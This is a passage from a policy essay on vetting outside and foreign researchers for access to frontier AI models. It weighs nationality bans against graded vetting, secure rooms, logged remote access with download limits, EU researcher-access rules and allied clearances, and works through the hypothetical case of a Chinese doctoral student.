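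The second recommendation, to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, is easy to overlook in a debate about vetting. If a company cuts the number of engineers who can copy the weights from 100 to 10, it removes 90 possible thieves without having to vet them, and it can afford thorough checks on the remaining 10.

The SL5 Task Force, which is working out what Level 5 of RAND's security scale would require in practice, has drafted a standard that combines graduated vetting with monitoring and access controls, according to Just Security. The scale rates the defences of a whole system, while graduated vetting determines how closely a company examines each person. A company needs system-wide defences as well as vetting, because even perfect vetting doesn't stop a hacker abroad.

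These standards are voluntary. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of frontier laboratories is a national security responsibility that Washington shouldn't leave to private business decisions. This makes sense if a theft would mostly harm people outside the company, since the company would then spend too little on preventing it. But a larger government role could give officials more say over which researchers get access.

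### Federal help with vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, testing defences together and helping with personnel vetting, but agencies do not have to offer vetting help.

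The deadline passed in early October. By early December, no agency or company appeared to have announced that such help had begun, though either might keep it quiet. Meanwhile, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, the National Security Agency (NSA) planned to have a new AI centre fully running in January 2027, and the CIA opened an office for corporate partnerships. The CIA office's stated purpose is to support the agency's missions, not to vet companies' staff.

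On 3 December, the companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed with officials to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have board committees meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the published milestones covers vetting, but if the auditors need to see unreleased models, the companies will soon have to decide how to screen the auditors.

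The memorandum also directed officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government, similar to the one the Institute for Law & AI proposed. The memorandum doesn't specify whether members must be citizens or hold clearances, so it is not yet clear whether foreign researchers could join.

Congress is considering both approaches. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights, and to recertify this information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. Companies would choose their own methods. A House intelligence bill would withhold intelligence funding from national laboratories that don't restrict access for nationals of designated countries, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027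 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

### California's law on background reports

Most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California, where the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act complicates deeper checks. When an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background, the act requires the employer to tell the person in writing what the investigation covers, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report.

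These rules protect applicants from secret and inaccurate files. They are awkward for counterintelligence, because a spy who reads her report learns what investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. A company can avoid many of the requirements by investigating with its own staff, which may be one reason to hire former intelligence officers. California still generally requires the company to share the public records it finds.

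Just Security suggests two remedies. Under the first, the government would do the sensitive part of the check, keep the evidence and send the company only a recommendation. Under the second, Congress would override the state's procedural rules only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

Both remedies would remove a protection for the applicant. If investigators confused her with another woman of the same name, she could correct the mistake under current law but might never hear about it under either remedy. A narrower exemption would let her see the facts in her file, such as jobs, addresses and companies she owns, and withhold only the analysts' conclusions about them. Spies would still learn a little from those facts, but much less than from a full assessment.

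### Access that asks less of the person

A company needs to trust a researcher less if she can't take anything dangerous away. Other fields have used secure rooms for years. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential records in such rooms, many of them at universities, and its staff review the results before releasing them. Foreign citizens can qualify if they have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. In American patent cases, experts hired by one company can often inspect a rival's source code on a computer with no internet connection, and can print only a limited number of pages.

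An AI company could offer something similar to safety researchers, with a staff member in the room and no phones allowed. The researcher would have to travel, which is hard for someone in Nairobi who needs a visa, and she could still memorise a useful idea. A secure room also doesn't solve the legal problem, because just letting a foreign person look at controlled technology can be a deemed export.

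With logged remote access, the researcher doesn't have to travel. She sends an experiment to the company's server, which runs it and returns only the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University in Boston, already does this with open-weight models. Researchers write code that reads or changes a model's activations, and the project's computers run it. A company could build the same kind of interface for a closed model.

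Limiting how much data each researcher can download could make a model's weights slow to steal. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the interface lets each researcher download one gigabyte a day. Even if a researcher found a way to send out the weights, copying them would take about 1,000 days.

The same limit affects honest research. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, each stored in two bytes, the full activations for one word fragment take up 2 megabytes. The researcher could download them for only 500 fragments a day, or about a page of text. She could instead train a simple detector for false statements on the company's server and download only the detector. It consists of about 10,000 numbers, one for each activation in the layer it reads, and fits in 20 kilobytes at the same precision.

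A download limit doesn't prevent every kind of theft. A short description of a training method might be worth more to a rival than a gigabyte of activations, and a harmful answer can be only a few sentences long. Companies would still need to review results and restrict some topics. The company can also see from the logs exactly what an evaluator is looking for, which is a problem if she is testing the company's claims. An independent body could hold the logs and open them only when there was evidence of misuse.

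### Platform data and allied clearances

In all of these designs, the company still chooses who gets access. The European Union took that choice away from large online platforms in its Digital Services Act, which lets "vetted researchers" request internal data to study risks to society.

A researcher applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. She must also show that she needs the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish her results free of charge. The regulator then sends the platform a formal request. If the platform doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, it has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator decides whether to change the request.

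None of these conditions concerns nationality, so a Chinese citizen at a Dutch university can qualify, though researchers without an institution are excluded. The procedure would need changes to work for frontier models. A duty to publish makes sense for a study of how a platform recommends videos, but not for a working method of getting bomb designs out of a model. The regulator would also need security experts who could judge whether a company's objection was genuine.

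Allied governments can also avoid repeating checks by accepting each other's clearances. Each NATO member vets its own nationals for access to the alliance's secrets, and many countries have similar bilateral agreements. If a cleared British official visits an American agency, the British government can confirm her clearance so that the Americans don't have to investigate her again. She still needs a reason to see the information, and the United States must have agreed to release it to Britain. Section 126.18 similarly allows a foreign government's clearance to replace a contacts test.

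Such an arrangement could help UK AISI, whose testers might otherwise face a separate check from every American company. But it would only help with vetting. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the US government's unpublished framework for reviewing models has left it unclear whether companies may share those models with foreign governments at all.

Mutual recognition can also make nationality a criterion again. Britain can clear an Indian citizen who has lived there long enough, but an ally may accept British clearances only for British citizens. A researcher from a country outside these agreements gains nothing from them, however well her colleagues know her.

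### A Chinese doctoral student

Suppose Mei, a Chinese citizen on a student visa, is in the third year of a doctorate in Michigan. She studies internal representations, the patterns of activations inside a model that correspond to ideas. She has built a detector that recognises when an open-weight model makes a statement it represents as false, and she wants to know if it works on a company's unreleased model.

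Under a nationality ban, the company refuses Mei without looking at her project. She can continue with open-weight models, and an American colleague could apply to run the experiment instead. If he isn't free or doesn't understand her method well enough, nobody runs it. The company avoids the risk from Mei, but it doesn't find out whether her detector would catch its own model lying.

Under graded vetting, the company first considers what access she needs. Her code can run on the company's server and read one layer of the model as the model processes 20,000 statements about geography and history, none of which concerns weapons. She doesn't need the weights or the source code. She will leave with a small detector and a table of error rates.

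The company then has to check whether it needs an export licence to show Mei any of this. If it does, it can apply for one or remove that part of the project.

The company next reviews the researcher's contacts. If her university pays her, she has no other job and her parents run a restaurant in Chengdu, the company could reasonably approve her for six months, log her experiments and review the results before she downloads them.

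If Mei also worked part-time for a Chinese military university, the company would have good reason to refuse her access, since her employer could ask her for anything she learned. If the company is vetting by risk, it should also refuse an American student with the same job.

The depth of access matters as much as the person. If Mei asked to take a copy of the weights back to Michigan, the company should refuse, as it should with any other outside student.

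### Where graded vetting can fail

A test based on foreign contacts can easily become a nationality ban in practice. Suppose 95 per cent of a company's Chinese employees have regular contact with someone in China, compared with 10 per cent of its other staff. If reviewers disqualify anyone with such contact, they will exclude nearly all the Chinese employees without mentioning citizenship. To avoid this, reviewers have to judge the kind of contact, which makes their decisions more vulnerable to prejudice. A company could test for bias by giving two reviewers the same file with different names and birthplaces and comparing their decisions.

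Thorough vetting also requires intrusive questions. Some researchers will refuse to answer them, and the experience of scientists during the China Initiative suggests that others will fear making a mistake on the form. The answers also need protection. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, a theft that officials linked to China. A file listing an AI engineer's debts, affairs and relatives abroad would be very useful to a foreign recruiter. Companies can reduce this danger by asking only what the tier requires and deleting the answers when the person's access ends.

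Thorough vetting burdens small groups most. If each check takes 100 hours, vetting all four people at a small evaluation organisation takes about ten weeks of one employee's time. They might have to repeat the process for each company whose models they test. Congressman Josh Gottheimer has argued that outside testers lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would have the NSA review the most powerful models before release. But a lack of clearances is partly due to the rules on who can get one. If every company accepted the decisions of a shared vetting body, a small group would have to go through the process only once.

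If the vetting body were part of the government, officials could influence who tests the models. A federal recommendation would formally be only advice, but a company might hesitate to admit an evaluator whom an agency had advised against, because the Commerce Department could respond with new controls. When the department lifted its June order, it stated that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An evaluator who had criticised the government's use of AI could not know whether that had counted against her.

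She would also have nowhere to appeal. Memorandum 11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and the six elements of a technology control plan don't include a review of refusals. Companies could still give a rejected researcher written reasons, a chance to correct errors and a second decision by someone who wasn't involved in the first. The US government gives rejected clearance applicants reasons as detailed as security allows, even when the job involves nuclear weapons, so a company worried that explanations would help spies could usually do the same for someone who wants to study its model.
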